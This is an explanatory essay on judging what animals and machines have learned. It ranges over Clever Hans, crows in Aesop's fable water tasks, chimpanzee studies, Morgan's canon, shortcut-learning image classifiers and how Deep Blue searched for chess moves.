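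Hans had a real skill that worked across an enormous range of questions. The language didn't matter either, though Schillings got no answers in French until he began to believe that Hans might understand it. About forty people got at least some answers, though Hans was dependable only with von Osten, Schillings and, after some practice, Pfungst.

Hans used the same skill in a few other tasks, following the questioner's movements or posture to nod, shake his head, step backwards and fetch coloured cloths. He was much less reliable with the cloths, where his only guide was the direction in which the questioner stood and looked. He chose correctly about a third of the time, whereas people who took his part in a similar laboratory task were right more than three-quarters of the time. Pfungst concluded that Hans saw small movements better than most people but had learned only a few responses to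 them; the wide range of subjects came from the questioners.

Von Osten could probably have trained another animal to give correct answers, but it too would have done so by watching people. Pfungst describes an earlier case, a dog called Kepler that belonged to the astronomer William Huggins. Kepler barked out square roots in return for cake, and never took his eyes off his master's face. Huggins was sure he was giving the dog some sign, but never found out what it was.

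Rewarding right answers can teach an animal a narrow rule even when nobody is signalling the answer. Rane and colleagues, in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, describe chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. The chimpanzees were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 rules for particular cases instead of a general rule about matching. In a similar task, pigeons trained on 24 pictures memorised the answers, while pigeons trained on up to 768 learned a general rule. The variety of an animal's training can therefore be a clue to what it has learned.

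### Helpers, hinderers and a disputed cue

Showing that a cue explains a success can be much harder. Mitchell describes one long dispute in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007 the psychologist J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants as young as six months a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Afterwards the infants nearly always reached for the helper. They showed no clear preference in control experiments that tested other explanations, such as a liking for upward motion. Hamlin's group concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

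In 2012 Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, but never bounced in the hinderer's episode. When they rebuilt the show and varied which episodes had the bounce, the infants' choices depended on where it appeared, and when both episodes had it, they chose each character half the time. Hamlin replied in 2015 that other small changes in the new show might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get up the hill.

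Scarf's group tested a possible cue by changing it, and the infants' choices changed too. But if Hamlin was right, the infants in the new show had little except the bounce to guide their choices. The experiment would then show that infants can use a bounce, but not that the infants in 2007 did. Pfungst largely avoided this problem because he could test the same horse with the same questioners who had produced the original successes.

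In 2024 a replication by 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper. This raises doubts about whether the general preference that both sides were trying to explain exists. Von Osten could still get correct answers from Hans after the investigation, so there was no doubt that the horse's success was real.

### Image classifiers that rely on cues

Training can also reward a computer program for using a cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined an older kind of image classifier, a program that labels pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data carried a tag giving their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on the tag. Like Pfungst, the researchers tested the cue both by removing it and by supplying it themselves. When they removed the tag from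 a horse picture, the program no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, the program labelled the car a horse.

More modern networks had the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on features such as markers on the image, and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The original test images came from the same sources as the training images, so a high score on them was little evidence that the networks could recognise the disease elsewhere.

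## Crows, chimpanzees and the understanding of cause

A crow that raises floating food by dropping stones into water solves the problem without hidden help, but researchers dispute what it has learned. If it understands why stones raise water, it should cope with unfamiliar tubes and objects. If it has learned only that dropping certain objects into certain tubes tends to bring food, it may do just as well until the objects or tubes change.

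### Stones, water and floating meat

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a half-full pitcher until it can reach the water. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found that rooks did much the same to reach a floating worm. Animals probably never do this in the wild, so the task is new to nearly all of them.

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, which makes them natural candidates for tests of causal understanding. For *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) caught six crows and trained them to drop stones down a tube onto a platform, which collapsed and released food. The crows then faced six tasks in which a cube of meat floated out of reach on a cork. Each crow was to have 20 trials at each task, but two lost interest before the end.

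| Choice | Crows | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Water-filled tube over sand-filled tube | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking objects over floating ones | 6 | 88% |
| Solid objects over hollow ones of the same weight | 5 | 89% |
| Narrow tube over wide tube, with equal water levels | 5 | 39% |
| Wide tube with high water over narrow tube with low water | 4 | 87% |
| Connected tube over unconnected tube (the "U-tube") | 4 | 49% |

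The 39% figure understates how well the crows did. An object raises the water further in a narrow tube, so a crow needed about two objects to get the meat from the narrow tube and about seven from the wide one. Crows that started with the wide tube usually continued until they had the meat, which added to the count of wrong choices. On the first drop of each trial, the crows chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

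In the U-tube test, the meat floated in a central tube that was too narrow for stones. A wider tube stood on each side, and a hidden pipe joined one of them to the central tube. The two wide tubes had different coloured marks, so a crow could have passed the test by noticing that stones dropped into the red tube, for example, raised the meat, but none of the crows did.

Jelbert and colleagues concluded that the crows had a "sophisticated, but incomplete" understanding of displacement, comparable to that of children aged five to seven. They suggested that this understanding might even explain why the crows failed the U-tube task, because a bird that knows how water normally behaves could have trouble learning that a stone in one tube raises the water in another. They also mentioned more ordinary explanations, such as that the crows couldn't watch two tubes at once.

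Later the same year Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, repeated most of these tasks with eight other crows and changed some details. Three of the five crows that completed the task of choosing between water and sand passed it, and all six that tried the object-choice tasks passed them. In the test with narrow and wide tubes, the researchers supplied four objects instead of twelve, so a crow could get the meat only from the narrow tube. Four of the six crows now preferred the narrow tube. Three of those four switched to the wide tube when it was the only one with enough water.

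The researchers also moved the two wide tubes of the U-tube 30 centimetres apart and gave each its own thin tube with food in it. One crow out of five, called Kitty, learned which colour worked. The researchers then removed the colours and uncovered the pipe, so that a crow could see which tubes were connected. All five crows failed, including Kitty, who had probably learned to go to a colour. The crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe.

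The better results with narrow and wide tubes are hard to interpret. Logan and colleagues think that a small supply of objects gave the crows a motive to be efficient. But with twelve objects the crows could get meat from either tube, and with four they could get it only from the narrow one, so a crow with no understanding of volume could also have learned from reward to choose the narrow tube.

### Trial and error, and a liking for certain objects

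The rival account is that the crows use associative learning, in which an animal learns to link events that occur together, or an action with its result. One form is trial-and-error learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has led to food.

The usual statistics don't distinguish trial-and-error learning from understanding. Suppose one crow starts by guessing and improves steadily until it is always right, while another chooses correctly three times out of four throughout. Both average 75% over 20 trials, about what Jelbert's crows scored with water and sand, but only the second crow seems to have known something at the start. In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalysed the published experiments with a method that separates a bird's initial preference from its later improvement. They found trial-and-error learning in many tasks and no good evidence of causal understanding. Hennefield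 and colleagues also attributed the birds' success to trial and error in a meta-analysis.

In *Performance of Azure-winged magpies in Aesop's fable paradigm*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) applied Ghirlanda and Lind's approach to six magpies. The birds preferred water to sand, heavy objects to light ones and solid objects to hollow ones. They ignored the width of the tube and the water level, and the three that finished the U-tube test failed it. Zhang's group concluded that the magpies succeeded partly through trial and error and didn't understand the causes involved.

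But trial and error within a task can't explain a correct first choice. On their first trials with water and sand, sinking and floating objects, and solid and hollow objects, Logan's crows chose correctly 15 times out of 17. A liking for certain objects would explain many of these choices, since solid, heavy things resemble the stones that the crows had dropped in training. To test this, Logan's group gave the crows solid and hollow objects to use on the collapsing platform, which had no water and worked equally well with both. The crows chose solid objects 95% of the time, and three of them had never used a water tube.

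Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, tried to reverse the preference for sinking objects. Their five crows initially dropped a sinking object first on 29 of 30 trials. The researchers then used a food dispenser that rewarded only floating objects, until the crows reliably dropped those first. Back at the water tube, the crows chose sinking objects for only 24% of their drops on the first trial and 53% over 20 trials. Crows in the two earlier studies, without this training, had managed 63% and 85%. The trained crows did come to prefer sinking objects, but took up to 30 trials to do so.

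A second experiment tested what the crows were learning as they improved. Four crows practised with red cubes, which sank, and blue balls, which floated. The cubes were always paired with a leaking tube, so the water never rose and the crows got nothing. The balls were paired with a tube that an experimenter topped up through a syringe, so the crows got their meat. A crow that had learned how the objects behave in water would choose cubes for an ordinary tube. On the first trial with an ordinary tube, the four crows dropped balls 49 times and cubes 3 times. They made so many useless drops by repeatedly fishing the balls out and dropping them back in.

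Miller and colleagues also consider whether the crows had some understanding but couldn't stop themselves from repeating an action that had just been rewarded. This is hard to test by measuring self-control separately. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, notes that dogs' self-control isn't consistent across tasks, so the tests may not be measuring a single thing. Even if the crows had some understanding, it would be little help with a new tube if they couldn't act on it.

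Reward alone doesn't explain the results either. New Caledonian crows typically need more than 100 trials to learn the trap tube, in which an animal has to move food along a tube without losing it down a hole, but they learned most of the water tasks in 20 or 30. In an experiment by Lucy Cheke and colleagues, Eurasian jays learned to choose sinking objects, but they didn't learn to choose between a red and a blue tube of woodchips when only one colour gave a reward. Seeing the food move closer after each useful drop may act as a small reward in the water tasks, but that doesn't explain why nearly every bird failed the U-tube task, where the food also moved closer.

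### The same tasks with children

Children who took the tests were less influenced by past rewards. Miller's group trained 17 of 29 children aged five to nine to prefer floating objects, then gave all 29 a choice between sinking and floating objects. The children chose sinking objects for 67% of their drops on the first trial and 80% over the first five, and the training made no significant difference. Children aged eight and nine preferred sinking objects from the first trial, while the younger ones needed a few attempts. Choosing between solid and hollow objects was harder, and the younger children took up to 20 trials to prefer the solid ones.

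Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018) separated usefulness from reward more thoroughly in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information*, a study of 184 children aged four to eleven. Some useful objects were paired with a leaking tube and earned nothing, while some useless ones were paired with a container that produced a reward anyway. The children then chose objects to use in an ordinary container. The four-year-olds' choices looked random. From about age seven or eight, what an object did to the water predicted a child's choices better than whether it had earned a reward. For the oldest group, aged ten and eleven, the best-fitting model left out past rewards.

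The comparison that makes the crows and the older children look very different isn't quite fair. Miller's crows had 30 training trials with the cubes and balls, whereas Loissel and colleagues gave each child at most one reward for each kind of object, which may be too little to form a habit. Children have also had years to learn what floats in the bath.

### What each account predicts

Crows that understand displacement and crows that learn from reward could get the same score on the standard tasks, but they should perform differently when the task changes.

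| New task | If crows understand displacement | If crows learn from reward and like familiar objects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid or hollow objects on a platform without water | No reason to prefer either | Solid objects | 95% solid |
| Ordinary water tube after rewards for floating objects | Sinking objects from the start | Floating objects at first, then a gradual change | 24% sinking on the first trial, 61% over 30 trials |
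| Narrow or wide tube, with enough objects only for the narrow one | Narrow tube from the start | Chance at first, then improvement | First choices no better than chance; four of six crows passed over 20 trials |
| U-tube with the pipe in view | Connected tube from the start | Chance at first, then improvement | 44% of drops into the connected tube; none of five crows passed |

A crow that understood water could still prefer solid objects, since the preference did it no harm on the platform. The platform result therefore mainly removes a reason to believe that crows understand water. Dropping floating objects is much stronger evidence against understanding, because it achieved nothing in an ordinary water tube. Both accounts have trouble explaining the last row, since the crows neither used the pipe nor learned from the food which tube was better.

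Overall, the reward account predicts these crows' behaviour better. If it is right, the crows should still succeed after changes that leave the familiar objects useful, such as a taller tube, but make mistakes whenever a familiar object stops working. Those mistakes should usually decline with practice.

### Chimpanzees and the sound of unwrapping

Associative explanations can also account for behaviour that looks generous. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) discusses an experiment in which Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees choose coloured tokens from a bucket. One colour earned the chimpanzee a piece of banana, and the other also earned a piece for a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the generous colour more often when a partner was there, and chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner's group took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive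 to the needs of others.

The experimenters had wrapped the banana in noisy paper so that a chimpanzee could hear when her partner was getting some. Heyes points out that each chimpanzee also heard the paper rustle just before she ate her own banana. Pavlov's dogs came to like a bell that preceded food, and the chimpanzees could have come to like rustling in the same way. A generous token produced two lots of rustling and a selfish one only one. With nobody next door, either token produced one lot, so a liking for rustling would have given a chimpanzee no reason to prefer either.

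A liking for the sound of rustling would explain both results without any concern for the partner. Heyes claims only that the experiment couldn't rule this out. An experimenter could test it by giving the partner unwrapped banana, or by playing a recording of rustling in an empty enclosure. The answer would also matter for transfer, because a chimpanzee that cared about her partner might help her in other ways, while one that only liked rustling would have no reason to.

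### Morgan's canon and its critics

Heyes warns against overlooking associative learning altogether, as Horner's group seems to have done, but also against assuming that an associative explanation is preferable whenever it fits the facts. People who make that assumption usually appeal to Morgan's canon, the preference for lower mental processes over higher ones that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan recommended in the 1890s. Morgan ranked instinct lowest, then intelligence guided by associative learning, and then reason, so he would probably have preferred the explanation based on the rustling paper.

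Morgan defended the rule on evolutionary grounds. He thought that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but not the reverse. The philosopher Elliott Sober has shown that this doesn't follow from Morgan's account of how faculties vary between species, which also allows a species to have the higher faculty without the lower. Later defenders argue that associative learning works so well that natural selection would seldom favour anything further, or that reasoning needs a large brain, which uses a lot of energy. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick replies that such considerations can favour either explanation. They favour the higher one if an animal has a large brain, lives in a complicated society or is closely related to a species that reasons, and chimpanzees meet all three conditions.

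Other defenders say lower explanations are simpler. But there are several kinds of simplicity, and an explanation with fewer kinds of mental process may need more steps or a bigger memory. Morgan himself didn't rely on simplicity. He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the humanlike one.

The canon amounts to setting the same low prior odds on reasoning for every species and every kind of behaviour. Fitzpatrick objects that the prior should depend on the case, which seems right. Nearly every animal tested can learn by association, so associative learning is always a candidate explanation, but an animal's ability to learn this way doesn't rule out other abilities.

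The psychologist Sara Shettleworth has defended associative explanations on other grounds. Critics often call them "killjoy", a word the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced to the subject. In *Clever animals and killjoy explanations in comparative psychology* (2010), Shettleworth replies that simple processes produce many impressive things in biology, such as the organisation of insect colonies. Psychologists have also found that simple and unconscious processes explain more of human behaviour than they had expected. If so, a simple explanation of what a chimpanzee does needn't widen the gap between chimpanzees and people. This defence is easier to accept than the canon, because it requires researchers to take simple explanations seriously without presuming that they are correct.

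### Could more experiments settle the question?

Heyes thinks researchers should look for cases where two explanations make different predictions, and test those. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, argue that this won't work for one important question, which is whether chimpanzees have abstract ideas such as force and connection or only keep track of relations they can perceive.

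The subjects were seven chimpanzees, aged 19 or 20, that had already taken part in hundreds of studies. Food sat on a sliding block with an upright peg. In one condition, a closed loop of rope went round the peg, so a chimpanzee could bring the block closer by pulling any part of the loop. In the other, the experimenter draped an untied rope round the peg. Pulling one end dragged the rope away, so the chimpanzee had to hold both ends to bring the block closer. Each chimpanzee had 12 trials with each rope.

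All the chimpanzees succeeded every time with the loop. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial and one on the second, but the group's success rate soon settled at 75% or more. One chimpanzee, Mindy, took hold of both ends at once on the first trial, but pulled only one end on the second and lost the food.

Povinelli and Henley argue that a chimpanzee could learn this fast without grasping how ropes transmit force. It needed to notice only that pulling one length of rope left the block still and pulling two moved it. Even perfect performance from the first trial wouldn't change their minds. An animal can make sense of a task only if the task resembles something it has met before, and that resemblance may explain the success. Researchers assume that their task is familiar enough for the animal to understand and too new for it to solve through familiarity alone,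 but they have no principled way of finding that level of familiarity.

Povinelli and Henley add that any animal with abstract ideas must also perceive relations, but an animal can perceive relations without having abstract ideas. Perceiving relations could therefore always explain an animal's success without abstract ideas. They conclude that giving animals objects and measuring how well or how quickly they master them cannot provide strong evidence of abstract reasoning.

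In a separate essay, Henley applies the argument to a 2019 experiment by Jelbert and colleagues. New Caledonian crows watched objects hanging in a breeze and seemed to infer which ones were heavy. The crows might have had an idea of weight as a cause, or they might only have represented something closer to experience, such as the effort of lifting an object.

Povinelli and Henley have a good case that success in these tasks never requires abstract reasoning, but success can still be evidence of it. Suppose 60% of chimpanzees with an idea of connection would take both ends of the rope on the first trial, compared with 15% of chimpanzees without it. A first-trial success would then quadruple the odds that a chimpanzee had the idea.

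Povinelli and Henley could answer that these figures are invented, and that they know of no theory of how quickly either kind of mind should learn a given task. This is a serious complaint about much of the research, but it shows only that the likelihood ratio is unknown, not that it is 1. The lower explanation also has a weakness. If perceived relations could account for any result, they didn't predict the one that occurred, and the explanation deserves little credit for fitting it.

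### Characteristic errors

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) argue for signature testing, which gives more weight to an animal's characteristic errors than to its successes.

Errors can count heavily against a particular explanation, though they can't prove that an animal reasons abstractly, for the reasons Povinelli and Henley give. If an understanding of water had controlled the crows' choices in Miller's second experiment, they would hardly have dropped floating balls 49 times out of 52.

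*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016) used the same approach with New Caledonian crows that began, without training, to drop stones onto a platform that released food when it collapsed. The crows paid no attention to an object's weight, which makes it less likely that they understood why the platform collapsed. Several explanations remained open. One is that a crow picks up a stone to extend its reach, finds the stone too short and lets go.

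An error, like a success, is informative only if the rival explanations make it unlikely. In the U-tube task, a bird that expects water to behave normally should be confused, while one that repeats whatever brings the food closer should pass. Jelbert's group therefore took the crows' failure as a possible sign of causal understanding. But a bird with no understanding might also fail if it couldn't watch two places at once, or if the tubes were too close together to tell apart. Kitty's success after Logan's group had moved the tubes makes this more plausible.

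Signature testing is more useful for predicting what an animal will do than for settling what it understands. Predicting how a crow will manage with a new tube requires knowing whether it pays attention to width, weight or past reward. But a crow with an abstract idea of volume and one that is just good at noticing when water rises might do equally well with almost any tube.

### Tests that make animals look worse than they are

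Errors can also come from the test. Object permanence is the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. In *Object permanence in dogs* (2009), Holly Miller, Thomas Zentall and colleagues hid an object in one of two containers at the ends of a beam, then rotated the beam. When they turned it 180 degrees, the dogs failed to find the object, as they had in earlier research. Someone could have concluded that dogs can't keep track of a hidden object that moves.

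But a half turn puts the empty container where the dog saw the object disappear. When the researchers turned the beam only 90 degrees, the dogs succeeded. They also succeeded when the beam stayed still and somebody led them round it. They failed again when they couldn't see which way the beam had turned, so they weren't finding the object by smell. The half turn probably tested whether the dogs could ignore the old location as well as whether they could follow the object.

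The trap tube underestimated apes in a similar way. Most apes failed when they had to push the food out with a stick. Jelbert and colleagues mention later studies in which apes did much better when they could pull the food, and all of them passed when they didn't need a tool.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a different way of underestimating animals in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). People tend to define a mental ability by an exaggerated idea of how well humans do, and then find that animals fall short. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", from anthropocentrism and confabulation. Morgan's canon doesn't prevent it, because it is only a rule against crediting animals with too much. To correct this, Buckner proposes David Hume's rule that if people and animals do the same thing, any explanation of it should apply to both.

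Research on the trap tube gives some support to Buckner's charge. In one control, researchers turned the tube over so that the trap was on top, where it couldn't catch the food. Animals that went on avoiding the trap seemed not to understand how it worked, but adult humans, who know that food doesn't fall upwards, made the same error. The error is therefore weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand the trap.

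Children's reasoning about water is also less impressive than the comparison with crows suggests. Most of the children who solved the U-tube learned which tube worked, and only some inferred a hidden pipe. Even in Loissel's oldest group, only 38% chose objects almost entirely by their effect on the water. Still, inflated standards can't fully explain the difference between crows and children, because Miller's group gave both nearly the same task and training affected the crows much more.

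### A simple mechanism with a wide range

Heyes finds that associative learning is one of the most widely useful processes in psychology, so an associative explanation of an animal's ability need not mean that the ability is narrow. Researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, and in insects, molluscs and flatworms. Animals use it to avoid poisonous food, recognise predators, find their way, defend territory and mate.

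People also learn by association. How efficiently they do so helps predict their scores on intelligence tests, even after allowing for working memory and processing speed. Heyes also cites evidence that associative learning contributes to imitation, judgements of cause and the feeling of controlling one's own actions. Most researchers who study associative learning think that people also reason, and none of this evidence implies that people learn only by association.

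What an animal has learned can be much narrower than its ability to learn. Clever Hans learned a few responses to small movements, but a horse that can learn from reward could have learned many other things. Miller's crows carried a learned preference for floating balls into a task where the balls were useless. In the earlier experiment, the same ability to learn from reward let the crows unlearn their preference for floating objects within 30 trials. This is close to method reuse, except that the animal does the retraining itself.

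Chollet looks for intelligence in the acquisition of new skills. By that standard, a crow that learns several unfamiliar tasks in 20 trials each has some general ability, even if it has no idea why water rises. But there are limits to what such birds learn. Cheke's jays couldn't learn which colour of woodchip tube led to a reward, and eight of the nine crows that tried the U-tube with coloured marks failed to learn which colour worked. Someone who knows that an animal learns this way should expect it to master many tasks with practice, especially where each useful action has a visible effect, but should be much less confident that it will get an unfamiliar task right the first time.

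## Deep Blue and chess by search

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, published a detailed account of how it chose its moves, whereas researchers have to infer how a crow solves a problem from its behaviour. People who agreed about Deep Blue's mechanism still disagreed about what its victory meant.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any programs able to beat everyone at chess "will be programs of general intelligence". One of them might refuse a game, he suggested, because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. If he was right, a program without general ability had almost no chance of winning, so a win would be very strong evidence of general ability. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in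 1979.

In February 1996 an early version of Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the match 4–2, but Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in an article that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. A machine that could only play chess had played close enough to the top level to refute Hofstadter's prediction. In May 1997 an improved version beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5.

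### How a program chooses a move by search

Search means choosing an action by generating possible continuations and comparing their outcomes. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a computer could do this. He ruled out two ways of playing perfectly as impractical. Following every line of play to the end of the game would mean examining about 10^120 lines, and looking up the right move in a dictionary of all possible positions, much like Block's table of conversations, would require about 10^43 entries. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is winning.

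Shannon's estimate was a simple score. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, then makes small adjustments for factors such as weak pawns and the number of moves available to each side.

The possible continuations form a game tree, which branches wherever a player has a choice. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, on the assumption that White will choose the highest score available and Black the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. Suppose that White has three moves, that Black has three replies to each, and that the program looks no further:

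| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, 8, 9 | 1 |
| C | 6, 2, 7 | 2 |

Move B could lead to a score of 9, but only if Black blundered. White should play A, which guarantees at least 3.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of 3. The first reply to B scores 1, so Black could hold White to 1 or less. That makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. After C, the first reply scores 6, which settles nothing, but the second scores 2, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions out of nine. (Alpha and beta are the running limits on the score that each player can already guarantee.)

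The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it had started with B, then tried C and then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives a formula for the best case, in which the program always happens to try the best move first. With W moves available at each turn and a depth of D turns, the number of final positions it must score is

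W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the first exponent is D/2 rounded up and the second is D/2 rounded down. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Chess players have about 35 moves to choose from, so a search eight turns deep, four for each player, has

35^8 ≈ 2.25 trillion final positions without pruning, and

35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 in the best case.

At 200 million positions a second, searching the full count would take about three hours and the pruned count about 0.015 seconds. Perfect pruning lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

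A program can't always try the best move first, because it doesn't yet know which move is best, but it can guess well, for example by trying captures early or by starting with the move that came out best in a shallower search. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In deeply searched positions where some move allowed the programs to skip the rest, they tried that move first more than 90% of the time. Earlier measurements had put several chess programs within a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 of the best case.

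### Deep Blue's chips and its chess knowledge

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that won in 1997. It had 30 general-purpose processors, which searched the first few turns of each line, and 480 special chips, which searched the last few and scored the resulting positions. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, puts its speed at about 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues say that speed was typical for quiet positions, and report an average of 126 million for the longer searches in the match. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about 12 turns.

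Stopping every line at the same depth causes an error called the horizon effect. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose a queen. A program searching eight turns ahead might give away four pawns because each sacrifice delays the loss of the queen. The queen is still on the board at the eighth turn, so the program scores the position as if the sacrifices had saved the queen.

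Chess programs reduce this error by following captures until the position settles down. Deep Blue also searched further along lines in which a player had only one good reply, such as the only way out of check. Each forced reply added credit to the line, and the machine searched deeper when the line had enough credit. In two test positions, a smaller version of the machine followed some lines for an estimated 40 turns. The engineers wanted this partly because strong players calculate such lines very deeply. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost to the correspondence player Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead.

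Deep Blue's scoring was far more elaborate than Shannon's. The chips detected about 8,000 features of a position, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns of pawns around a king. The value of a rook, for instance, depended partly on whether pawns blocked its path and whether those pawns might soon be exchanged. The engineers created and tuned most of these features by hand. After the defeat in 1996 they spent most of their time on the scoring and added features to deal with mistakes that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed.

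For the opening, Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared about 4,000 positions. Deep Blue also used 700,000 recorded grandmaster games. A move that strong players had often chosen got a bonus worth up to half a pawn. If one move's bonus was much larger than the others', the machine could play it without searching.

Deep Blue's strength came partly from the speed of its search and partly from knowledge of chess, most of it supplied by people. Kasparov (2010) later wrote that it had won by "brute number-crunching force", but Hsu had doubted before the match that speed alone would be enough. The chess knowledge helps explain the victory, but it doesn't make the victory better evidence that Deep Blue's ability would transfer to other tasks.

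Deep Blue was robust in one respect, because it could search from any legal position, familiar or not. Playing the same opponent repeatedly was harder. In Horgan's 1996 interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, says that Kasparov changed his style after losing the first game. Deep Blue couldn't learn from a loss in this way. The rules allowed the engineers to alter the program between games, but they were wary of changes they had no time to test.

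### Where the same method could work

Search of this kind needs three things that chess provides. The rules must be known, so that the program can list every available move. The program must be able to work out exactly what each move leads to, which is easy in a game with no dice or hidden cards. It also needs a quick way to score an unfinished game that is right often enough to be useful. Counting pieces is a crude way to do this, but a player who is a queen ahead usually wins.

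Other board games meet these conditions, and the programs that Plaat and colleagues tested used the same basic search for checkers and Othello as for chess. Hsu suggested shogi, or Japanese chess, as the next target. For shogi, engineers could have reused Deep Blue's search algorithm and their experience of running it on hundreds of processors, but they would have had to replace nearly everything else. Deep Blue's chips contained an eight-by-eight array of circuits wired for the moves of chess pieces, and its 8,000 features described chess positions.

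Shannon had hoped that chess methods would be reused much more widely. He thought a solution to chess might help with designing circuits, routing telephone calls, translating languages, orchestrating melodies and making logical deductions. Some of these tasks are much closer to chess than others. Logical deduction has exact rules, so a program can list the possible next steps, but it is hard to judge whether a half-finished proof is going well. Translation doesn't even have a short list of legal moves, and there is no simple count that separates good sentences from bad ones.

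IBM's next famous game-playing system took a different approach. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team explains that Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used machine learning on large amounts of text, including Wikipedia. A quiz has simple rules, but searching through possible moves can't answer questions about the real world.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

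Shannon also predicted that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Many people chose the second option. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes a near-consensus after Deep Blue's victory that playing chess didn't require intelligence, since a simple search algorithm and a huge database could do it. The paper calls this AI's "ever-moving goalpost", which McCorduck had also complained about.

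Even Tan, a member of the Deep Blue team, said in 1996, "This chess project is not AI." He explained that people call a problem AI until they understand it well enough to reduce it to computation. By that definition, AI can never succeed at anything that people understand. In 1996 Kasparov felt that Deep Blue was showing the first signs of intelligence he had sensed in a machine, but in 2010 he compared its intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

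The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) defended Deep Blue in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written a few days after the match. He agrees that the machine was too narrow to count as intelligent, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejects the argument that it had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". He says any real explanation of intelligence must refer to smaller steps that are not intelligent themselves, just as a single neuron isn't intelligent.

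McDermott supposes that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 others the grandmaster has studied. The right comparison simply comes to mind, so we call it insight. If a computer checked the same 10,000 positions one by one, we would call that blind, though it would reach the same result. He concludes that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent. He adds that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

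Hofstadter had used the same comparison for the opposite purpose. The two men could agree on every fact about Deep Blue and still disagree about whether "thinking" names a result, like flying, or one way of achieving it, like flapping. This disagreement matters less for transfer than it seems to, because McDermott's argument shows only that a mechanism made of simple steps can be intelligent. It gives no reason to expect this one to be useful outside chess, and he doesn't claim that it would be.

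The argument that the change of mind was a correct update starts with what researchers had expected. Chollet quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who in 1973 listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, perception, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities too. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, because a machine can play chess well by taking shortcuts that people can't.

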